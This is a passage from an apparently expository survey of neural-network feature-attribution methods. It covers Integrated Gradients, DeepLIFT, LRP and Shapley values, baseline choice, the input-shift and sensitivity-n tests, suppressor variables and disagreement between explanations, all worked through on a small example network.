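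A and B are the same function. When x1 is at least 1 their formulas match, and when it is smaller both return 0. Working the methods out at (3, 1), where the output is 1, with the baseline (0, 0), gives:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, biases ignored | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
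| LRP, epsilon rule, biases included | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance because the chain rule holds for slopes but not for ratios of finite changes. LRP breaks it in the third row but not in the fourth. The epsilon rule with biases equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, and the gradient depends only on the function. So the objection applies to some LRP rules and not to others. (The version in the last row fails completeness instead, since its scores add up to 2.)

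Sundararajan and colleagues defend implementation invariance by pointing out that training can end at either of two sets of parameters that compute the same function, depending on where it started. It would be odd for the explanation to depend on the starting point. This argument is convincing if we want to explain the function. But someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output has a reason to want different explanations for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

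### Is Integrated Gradients the only acceptable method?

Integrated Gradients' inventors acknowledged that other methods also satisfy the three axioms, so they added more. *Linearity* requires that if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *Dummy* requires that a feature the function ignores gets zero attribution. *Symmetry* requires that two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

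"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" then considered every path from the baseline to the input. Each path gives an attribution that credits each feature with the change in output due to that feature's own movement along the path. The paper called these path methods and argued that only they satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

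Neither claim is correct as they stated it. They took the claim about path methods from the economics of cost sharing, where the problem is to divide a project's cost among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the theorem there assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for networks in general, because their outputs can fall as an input rises and attributions can be negative. Without these assumptions, paths that double back are also allowed.

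The function x1·x2 shows what can go wrong. Suppose we explain its value at (1, 1) starting from the baseline (0, 0), and take the path through (2, 0) and then (2, 1). On this path x2 gets a score of 2 and x1 gets −1. These scores satisfy the axioms, but x1's score is negative even though the product never decreases as x1 grows.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding another axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. This leaves very many methods, including Integrated Gradients, all of which are either path methods whose features never reverse direction or averages of such methods.

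The argument for the straight line has a different gap. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, observe that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features are equal at both the baseline and the input. In all other cases the path can curve. The axiom does not apply to f(2, 1) in the example network, because x1 and x2 are not interchangeable. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a practical method whose path adapts to the network, and proves that it also preserves symmetry.

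Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. The gradient of max(x1, x2) does not exist anywhere on the line x1 = x2, so there are no gradients to average on a path along that line. The same problem occurs in the example network with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). They proved completeness for the usual kinds of network, provided the gradient exists almost everywhere along the path.

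Several correct uniqueness results came in 2023. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single non-reversing path that satisfies symmetry and *affine scale invariance*. Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions as long as the input, the baseline and the model all change to match.

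Their other results replace these axioms with others, such as a rule for dividing up products. For the function x1¹⁰⁰·x2, with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x1 100/101 of the output because x1 appears a hundred times in the product and x2 only once. Anyone who finds this split fair has a reason to prefer the method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and they expect other axioms to suit other uses.

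These theorems therefore show which axioms a person accepts by choosing Integrated Gradients. They don't show that anyone has to accept those axioms, and they don't help in choosing a baseline, because Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms with every baseline.

### The Shapley value

The best-known rival among the averages of paths is the Shapley value. It goes back to a 1953 paper on games with many players, and the attribution method SHAP applies it to machine-learning models. We start at the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, crediting each with the change in output at its turn. The credit depends on the order, so we take the average over all orders. With n features there are n! of them:

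```
φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ over orders [ f(just after switching i) − f(just before switching i) ]
```

The example network has two orders:

| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | −1 | 2 |
| x2, then x1 | −2 | 3 |
| Average | −3/2 | 5/2 |

The interaction of −1 is divided equally, which is one of the three ways of assigning it that seemed reasonable at the outset.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value differ most clearly on the function min(x1, x2). At (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0), the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is always the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, since the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Shrikumar and colleagues called it misleading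 to give everything to one input, because both are relevant to a minimum. The answers differ because Integrated Gradients moves all the features from their baseline values together, while the Shapley value treats each feature as either fully present or absent.

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule also assigns all the importance to the smaller input, so Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel. It separates the positive and negative changes entering each unit and averages their effects over the two orders in which they can be added. This is a Shapley value with two players, computed separately at each unit.

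The DeepLIFT paper tested RevealCancel on artificial DNA sequences in which a network had to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this. The paper kept the Rescale rule for the convolutional layers because it produced less noise, so here too the choice of rule was partly based on which gave better results.

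On the example network the methods now compare as follows, all with the baseline (0, 0):

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients; DeepLIFT, Rescale | −2/3 | 5/3 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | −5/3 | 8/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | −3/2 | 5/2 | 1 |

The Shapley value has an advantage that the table doesn't show. It uses only outputs, so its attributions change smoothly with the input if the output does. Integrated Gradients uses slopes, and Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks its attributions can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the input. In the example network, moving x1 from just above 1 to just below it, with x2 at 1, hardly changes the output. However, the whole straight line from the baseline to the input shifts from one side of x1 = x2 to the other, so the Integrated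 Gradients attribution jumps from about (−0.5, 1.5) to about (−2.5, 3.5). The Shapley value stays close to (−1.5, 2.5).

Its great disadvantage is the amount of computation it needs. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and going through them in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, so in practice people have to approximate it.

### What the baseline decides

So far the baseline has been (0, 0). Here is what happens to Integrated Gradients at the same input when we change it:

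| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (−2/3, 5/3) |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (−2, 0) |
| (2, 1/2) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

With the baseline (0, 1), x1 gets all the credit. x2 loses its share because it has the same value in the input and the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. As the third row shows, this doesn't determine which baseline to use. They illustrate the problem with a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. A comparison with that picture would reflect the microscope as well as the elephant. So they also ask that the baseline carry no signal. They admit that random noise meets this requirement as well as a black image does, but they prefer black partly because it can give cleaner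 pictures of edges.

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels zero attribution, whatever the gradient. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the method into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. For a black pixel, that distance is zero. In a photograph of a blackbird, an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, the bird might therefore receive no attribution.

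The choice of baseline also matters inside language models. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to single layers of BERT, a language model, and found that the baseline for the attention step mattered more than the baseline for the step after it. The best configurations used the word's own vector as the attention baseline. This forces the word's contribution to itself to be zero, so they had to estimate that contribution another way.

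Changing the baseline can nearly double the faithfulness score of Integrated Gradients on image classifiers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 500 ImageNet pictures using DiffID, a faithfulness score where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture.

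### The input-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned baseline dependence into an objection. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then they made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. They changed only the biases of the first layer, by exactly the amount needed to cancel the shift:

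```
b2 = b1 − w·m        (m is the constant added to the input, here −1 everywhere)
```

The two networks have the same weights and give the same outputs for corresponding digits. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable method should therefore give the same maps for both networks, a requirement they called input invariance.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" tests whether attributions stay the same when the same shift is added to every input and the network's first-layer bias is adjusted to cancel it. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet passed, while gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros failed. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value moves with the shift. But this version also failed when the shift was a picture of a checkered box instead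 of a constant, and traces of the box appeared in the attribution maps. The paper also uses a shift designed from a drawing of a cat to make gradient times input return a chosen attribution.

We can repeat the experiment on the example network by subtracting 1 from x2 and adjusting the biases. The input (2, 1) becomes (2, 0), and the output is still 1. Gradient times input changes from (0, 2) to (0, 0), and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros changes from (−2/3, 5/3) to (−2, 0). The new Integrated Gradients result is the same as the attribution for the baseline (0, 1) in the original network, because (0, 0) now represents that point.

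This suggests a defense of Integrated Gradients. In the digit experiment, a vector of zeros meant a black image for the first network and a white one for the second, so the maps differ because each measures importance relative to a different image. Affine scale invariance, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use to single out the method, guarantees that the attributions stay the same if the baseline shifts along with the input. This also covers the checkered box, provided that the box is also added to the baseline.

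The experiment shows that "use zeros" does not define absence, since the meaning of zero depends on how someone prepared the data. It does not show that Integrated Gradients is inconsistent. The objection is more serious for gradient times input, which has a built-in zero baseline that the user can't change. Kindermans and colleagues add that a bad choice of baseline may go unnoticed with sound or text, where people can't easily check a map by eye.

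### Inputs that never occur

Unnatural inputs are a problem for computing attributions as well as for testing them, because any strange behaviour of the network on such inputs affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection to the Shapley value, which mixes the input with the baseline in every possible combination. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, can have the same problem. The points on the straight line from a black image to a photograph are dimmed copies of the photograph, which seems fairly harmless. For text, though, the line passes through vectors that correspond to no words, and the researchers concede that their all-zero baseline isn't a valid input either.

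The average of the data can have the same problem. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a physical system may never reach its mean state. It also argues for explicit baselines, since they at least make clear what question is being asked.

One remedy is to use the data to define what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to do this for the Shapley value. The first replaces the absent features with values from a reference, which may create impossible combinations. The second averages the network's output over realistic inputs that share the values of the features still present. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. The second version requires estimates of how thousands of features vary together, and it can give credit to a feature the network ignores if that feature is correlated with one the network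 uses.

Another remedy is to use many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) explains that each baseline encodes a different notion of what it means for a feature to be missing, so relying on a single one is arbitrary. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the training data. A simpler method averages the attributions from a black and a white baseline, so that black pixels can get credit. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence, which keep its letters but destroy its patterns. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues against treating all baselines equally and weights each one by a fitness score.

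Lundstrom and colleagues show that averaging also changes the sum of the attributions, which becomes the output minus the average output over the baselines. In the example network, averaging over (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives (−4/3, 5/6), which adds up to −1/2 because the average output at the two baselines is 1.5. The result depends less on any single baseline, but someone still has to choose the set. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a doctor who wants to know why a scan differs from a healthy one, a single well-chosen healthy scan could be a better baseline than the average of everything in the training set.

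## Which methods compute the same thing, and when

Here are the attributions of the example network at (2, 1), sorted by the score of x1. Methods that need a baseline use (0, 0).

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | x1 comes out as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 2 | helpful |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | helpful |
| LRP, α = 2, β = −1 | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 | helpful |
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | 2 | irrelevant |
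| Gradient times input; LRP, epsilon rule | 0 | 2 | 2 | irrelevant |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | −0.16 | 2.15 | 1.99 | harmful |
| LRP, epsilon rule, bias shared among inputs | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1 | harmful |
| Integrated Gradients; DeepLIFT, Rescale | −2/3 | 5/3 | 1 | harmful |
| Shapley value | −3/2 | 5/2 | 1 | harmful |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | −5/3 | 8/3 | 1 | harmful |
| Occlusion | −2 | 2 | 0 | harmful |
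| Deconvolution | −2 | 4 | 2 | harmful |

The methods agree that x2 helps, though its score ranges from 1/3 to 4. They don't agree on whether x1 helps, hurts or does nothing. (The gradient matches gradient times input here only because x1's slope is 0 and x2 happens to be 1.)

Two of the rows each contain a pair of methods with different origins. Ancona and colleagues rewrote LRP and DeepLIFT as gradients with one part replaced, which let them work out when such matches must occur.

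### Replacing the slope with a ratio

To compute a gradient, we follow every route from a feature to the output, multiply the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along each route, and add up the routes. Now suppose we keep the weights and the routes but replace each slope f′(z) with some other number. Multiplying the result by the input, or by the input minus the baseline, gives different methods depending on that number:

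```
gradient times input:   f′(z)
epsilon-LRP:            f(z) / z
DeepLIFT, Rescale:      (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)
```

Here z is the sum that enters a unit at the input, and z̄ is the same sum at the baseline.

DeepLIFT needs almost no proof, because it already combines the weights and these ratios along routes in the same way.

The proof for epsilon-LRP works down from the output. Suppose that the relevance of a unit i is its activation x_i times D_i, the modified derivative of the output with respect to x_i. This holds at the output, whose relevance is its own value. The epsilon rule passes a fraction w_ij·x_j / z_i of the relevance down to unit j, and since x_i = f(z_i), we can rearrange the message:

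```
(w_ij · x_j / z_i) · x_i · D_i  =  x_j · w_ij · (f(z_i) / z_i) · D_i
```

The messages from all the units above sum to x_j times the modified derivative for x_j. The same form therefore holds one layer down, and so on to the input features. The proof assumes that ε is negligible and that the biases absorb their share of the relevance, so it doesn't cover the version that divides the bias among the inputs.

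One practical benefit is that a programmer can implement LRP without writing a separate backward pass. The programmer tells the software to use a different derivative for the activation function, computes the gradient as usual and multiplies it by the input. Ancona and colleagues print the code, which is five lines long.

Researchers still compute LRP this way for language models, with extra rules for attention and normalisation. To investigate why a model chose a wrong word over a right one, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes the difference between the two words' scores to the input, using AttnLRP as a modified gradient times input. This takes a single backward pass, which matters because the inputs for one of the paper's benchmarks average more than 12,000 tokens. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt et al., 2026)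 uses an LRP-modified gradient to choose which neurons to adjust to make a model perform a task. It replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of output to input, as in the second line above.

The modified gradient is still an estimate from a single point. Ernst and colleagues took the 16 neurons with the highest predicted effect on an English-to-French task and adjusted a sample of them one at a time, and some of these adjustments lowered the score of the correct word. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that gradient-based attributions can be unreliable approximations of the effects of intervening on a model.

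### When the ratios coincide

For a ReLU, f(z)/z and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input in every ReLU network.

With other activation functions, the two methods can give different results. The function tanh levels off at 1, so at z = 3 its slope is 0.01, while the ratio f(z)/z is 0.33. Epsilon-LRP therefore still passes relevance through such a saturated unit, while gradient times input passes almost none. The ratio makes sense here because tanh(0) = 0, so it equals the average slope between 0 and z.

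The sigmoid function doesn't have this property, since its value at 0 is 0.5. At z = 0.01 the ratio of output to input is about 50, although the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid units. It concentrated the scores on a few features, and the researchers suspected that these large ratios were the cause.

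Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0. Under these conditions a zero input produces a zero in every unit, so z̄ and f(z̄) are both zero, and DeepLIFT's ratio (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) reduces to epsilon-LRP's ratio, f(z)/z.

The example network violates the first condition because h1 has a bias of −1. As a result, the ratio for h1 is 2/3 in DeepLIFT but 2/2 = 1 in epsilon-LRP. The two methods have the same ratios at h2 and h3, so the bias at h1 causes the entire difference between (0, 2) and (−2/3, 5/3).

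If we delete the bias, the output at (2, 1) becomes 2, and both methods give (0, 2), as does Integrated Gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking the input towards zero shrinks every z in proportion and doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the gradient stays the same all the way to the baseline.

Four methods give x1 a contribution of zero, but setting x1 to zero in this network raises the output from 2 to 4. The methods give the same result because they all depend on the same slopes, so together they provide no more evidence about x1 than one of them would alone.

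### DeepLIFT as an approximation of Integrated Gradients

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree on the example network, even with the bias, because each route to the output passes through only one ReLU. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline. For each route, this is the same as averaging that ReLU's slope, which gives DeepLIFT's ratio.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can differ once a network has a second hidden layer. Each route then contains two slopes that change along the line, and the average of their product is generally not the product of their averages. The sums entering the second layer also no longer change at a steady rate. Deng and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two methods are still equivalent within each layer, so DeepLIFT amounts to Integrated Gradients applied one layer at a time.

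The approximation breaks down when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The counterexample given by Ancona and colleagues is

```
h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2)
```

The output is 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The ratio is 1/2 at the first ReLU and 1 at the second. The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which is 1 in both cases. So DeepLIFT gives x1 a score of 2 · 1/2 · 1 = 1 and x2 a score of 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. These scores add up to 2 rather than 1, so DeepLIFT does not satisfy completeness here, although it was designed to. Integrated Gradients gives (3/4, 1/4), which adds up to 1.

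DeepLIFT credits each factor in a product with the entire product. Ali and colleagues found the same double counting when they applied gradient times input to attention. In 2017 the problem arose in practice mainly in LSTMs, networks for text that use multiplication to control which information they keep.

### Sensitivity-n

When methods differ, we need a way to tell what each is good for. Ancona and colleagues found that, on an image of a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle of the digit and occlusion did not. They then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. At first, the output changed faster under occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels it changed faster under that of Integrated Gradients. Their explanation is that removing a single pixel from the middle has little effect while its neighbours remain, but removing many together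 has a large effect.

This led them to a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the scores in the group add up to the change in output when we remove the whole group:

```
Σ_{i in group} R_i  =  S(x) − S(x with the group set to zero)
```

If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. If n is 1, it is the definition of occlusion. The example network has only three groups to check:

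| | x1 alone | x2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when removed | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of scores, occlusion | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of scores, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT | −2/3 | 5/3 | 1 |
| Sum of scores, gradient times input or epsilon-LRP | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 but not Sensitivity-2, and Integrated Gradients does the reverse. No pair of attributions can satisfy both, because Sensitivity-1 requires −2 for x1 and 2 for x2, which sum to 0, while Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 1. Removing either feature also removes the interaction of −1, so adding the two separate drops counts it twice.

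Ancona and colleagues state as a theorem that the five methods they compare (gradient times input, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and occlusion) satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. The proof that linearity is sufficient is short. If the output is a sum of terms a_i·x_i plus a constant, every slope and every ratio is constant, so all five methods give a_i·x_i, and removing a group of inputs removes exactly their terms from the output.

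The other direction is slightly wrong as stated. The proof assumes that any model that isn't linear has two features whose effects don't add up. But ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) isn't linear, and its features don't interact. All five methods give each feature its own ReLU's output, which satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. Interactions make this impossible, because N features form 2^N − 1 groups, and an attribution, with only one number per feature, can't record effects that belong to groups. Deep networks are full of interactions, so the error hardly weakens the result for them.

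### How close the methods come

No method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For a given n, they drew 100 random groups of n features from an input and computed the correlation between the sum of the scores and the change in output. They averaged the correlation over 1,000 inputs per dataset and repeated the process for n from 1 up to about 80% of the features. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, ImageNet and IMDB (film reviews). On MNIST they tested two kinds of network, each with four activation functions.

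Occlusion correlated best for small groups, which is guaranteed at n = 1, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were the better choice for larger groups. DeepLIFT stayed so close to Integrated Gradients that Ancona and colleagues recommend it as a faster substitute, except for the LSTM trained on film reviews, where multiplications inside the network make the approximation poor.

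All five methods agreed on a simpler network for the same reviews, which had one hidden layer, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. This suggests that the network was adding up the words almost independently of their context, without being designed to. Both networks had an accuracy of 87.3%, so the LSTM's added complexity did not improve accuracy on this task.

The attribution scores were signed, and high correlations showed that features can count against a class. This is evidence against deep Taylor decomposition's assumption that the input contains no contradictory evidence. But on Inception V3, the large ImageNet network, the four gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether a pixel raised or lowered the class score.

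The test has two weaknesses. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every score would not change the result. The test also removes a pixel by setting it to zero, which is a medium grey because the pixels were rescaled to run from −1 to 1. On MNIST, where the background is −1, removing a background pixel therefore turns it grey. The results describe how well each method's scores predict the effect of greying out random pixels, which is reasonable to measure but not obviously the same as a pixel's importance.

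### All the methods agree on the hum

Kindermans and colleagues, in the paper that introduced PatternNet, denied that linear models are a safe starting point for a theory, even if all five methods agree on such models. They wrote that deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP "do not produce the theoretically correct explanation for a linear model".

Their argument rests on an example with two microphones. The first records a voice plus a hum (x1), the second records only the hum (x2), and the model computes x1 − x2 to recover the voice. They call the voice the signal and the hum the distractor. If the voice is 1 and the hum is 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. With a zero baseline, all five methods give the attribution (4, −3), as does the Shapley value. If the hum grows to 30, the attribution becomes (31, −30), although the voice and the output have not changed. The attribution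 satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n, so no test that sets features to zero will detect this problem.

If the second microphone picked up the hum at only half strength, the model would need a weight of −2 to cancel it, twice the size of the weight on the microphone with the voice. The weights alone therefore can't show where the signal is.

Kindermans and colleagues proposed a second method, PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by the signal direction that PatternNet learns from data. In this example that direction is (1, 0), so the attribution is also (1, 0), which assigns the whole output to the first microphone. They describe this as deep Taylor decomposition with the distractor as the root point. The distractor here is (3, 3), which is what the microphones would record if the speaker fell silent and the hum continued.

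But Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also give (1, 0) if we use (3, 3) as the baseline. Much of the dispute is therefore about the baseline. A baseline of zero removes both the voice and the hum, while (3, 3) removes only the voice. PatternAttribution adds a way to estimate such a baseline from data, which is valuable because nobody knows what the distractor is in real photographs.

They also tested whether deep networks resemble the microphones. For individual neurons in VGG-16, they subtracted an estimate of the signal from the neuron's input and measured how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from what remained. A good estimate should leave little to predict. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights did barely better than random directions, while learned directions did much better. This is decent evidence that the weights in a deep network mostly don't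 point along the signal.

The evidence for the resulting heatmaps is more mixed. Kindermans and colleagues covered patches of the picture in order of attribution and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. The learned estimator that solves the microphone example did poorly. Confidence fell fastest with a more elaborate version, which learns separate directions for when a neuron is on and when it is off.

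### What the model uses and what the data contain

Statisticians call a feature like the second microphone a suppressor. It has no association with the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but because blood pressure normally rises with age, a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

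Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out formulas for many methods on a two-feature problem of this kind. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. So did pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness that removes features and measures how much worse the model does. The methods that gave it zero all used statistics of the training data. (The paper also states that Integrated Gradients credits the suppressor for any baseline other than the input itself. That is a mistake, since a baseline with the same value of x2, such as (3, 3) above, gives it zero.)

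Haufe and colleagues conclude that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Otherwise, they argue, people will misuse attributions to check models against expert knowledge or to look for causes of disease.

One reply is that the model does use x2, since turning up only the second microphone changes the output, and an engineer maintaining the system needs to know this. Haufe and colleagues answer that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature, because the output is statistically independent of x2. If the hum in the room gets louder, both recordings change and the output doesn't. Both sides are right about the microphones, but one is considering an intervention on a single recording and the other an intervention on the room.

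Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between two versions of the Shapley value, one that ignores correlations between features and one that takes them into account, depends on the application. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average values, in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the version that ignores correlations. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the version that takes correlations into account found more of those genes.

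The loan result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the first version's score for a feature is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average. The example still shows that the choice of version depends on the question, since a rejected applicant is asking about the bank's model and a biologist is asking about the cells. However, Wilming and colleagues show that the version of the Shapley value that takes correlations into account also credits suppressors.

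Requiring a statistical association can also exclude features that matter, because, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out, features can carry information together that none of them carries alone. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ. Neither flip alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it, so an explanation that gave both zero would be useless.

The reply to Kindermans and colleagues seems the stronger position when the goal is to explain what a network computes, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses. Their objection applies to what people infer from the result. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature. Clark and colleagues likewise point out that a network might respond to an uninformative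 watermark in their pictures only to subtract it, and that "correcting" such a network could make it worse. An attribution can accurately identify a feature the model uses without showing whether the model relies on it directly or uses it to correct another feature.

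## How far explanations of the same prediction disagree

The methods disagreed on whether x1 helps, hurts or has no effect in the example network, but a two-input network built for illustration is weak evidence about ordinary models. To find out how often real explanations conflict, researchers first had to decide what counts as a conflict.

### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-four thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Instead, the data scientists compared which features ranked highest (21 of the 25), whether those features counted for or against the prediction (19), what order they came in (18), and how particular features, such as salary and credit score,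 ranked against each other (16).

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the top k features of each explanation, meaning the k features with the largest scores regardless of sign:

- *Feature agreement* is the fraction of the top k that the two explanations share.
- *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both.
- *Sign agreement* counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
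- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two compare the order of all the features, or of any set the user picks. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and there are n features, then

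```
ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))
```

These measures can contradict each other. Here are three invented rankings of the features behind a loan decision:

| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Debt | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Savings | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Years in job | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Age | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Length of loan | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Shares of top two in common with A | | 0 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with A | | 0.54 | 0.43 |

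C matches A perfectly on feature agreement for the top two features and B doesn't match it at all, but B is closer to A by rank correlation. An applicant who hears only the two main reasons would care about feature agreement.

The measures also have different chance levels, so comparing their values is misleading. With seven features and k = 5, any two explanations share at least three of their top five, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings average 0.71. Random rankings average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. Rank agreement is also very strict. Moving the last feature to first place and leaving the rest in order changes every feature's position, so rank agreement drops to zero.

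### Six methods on four kinds of data

Krishna and colleagues compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs. LIME alters the input many times, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses its coefficients as scores.

| Data | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 4,937 criminal defendants | 7 facts per person | logistic regression, neural network, two kinds of tree ensemble |
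| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants | 20 facts per person | the same four |
| AG News: sentences on four topics | words | LSTM |
| PASCAL VOC: 1,449 photographs | pixels or larger segments | ResNet-18, an image classifier |

They applied only LIME and KernelSHAP to the tree ensembles because those models have no gradients. For methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that more would barely have changed the scores, so sampling noise is not the main cause of the disagreement described below.

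For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. For every COMPAS model with gradients, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad by every measure, as did gradient times input with Integrated Gradients. The methods in one of these two groups disagreed strongly with those in the other.

As in the investment example, the gradient and SmoothGrad estimate slopes, while the other two estimate contributions. The split appeared even for logistic regression, whose score is linear before it is converted to a probability. Much of this disagreement therefore has nothing to do with deep networks. Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network, and stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, and that rankings can differ in more ways when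 there are more features.

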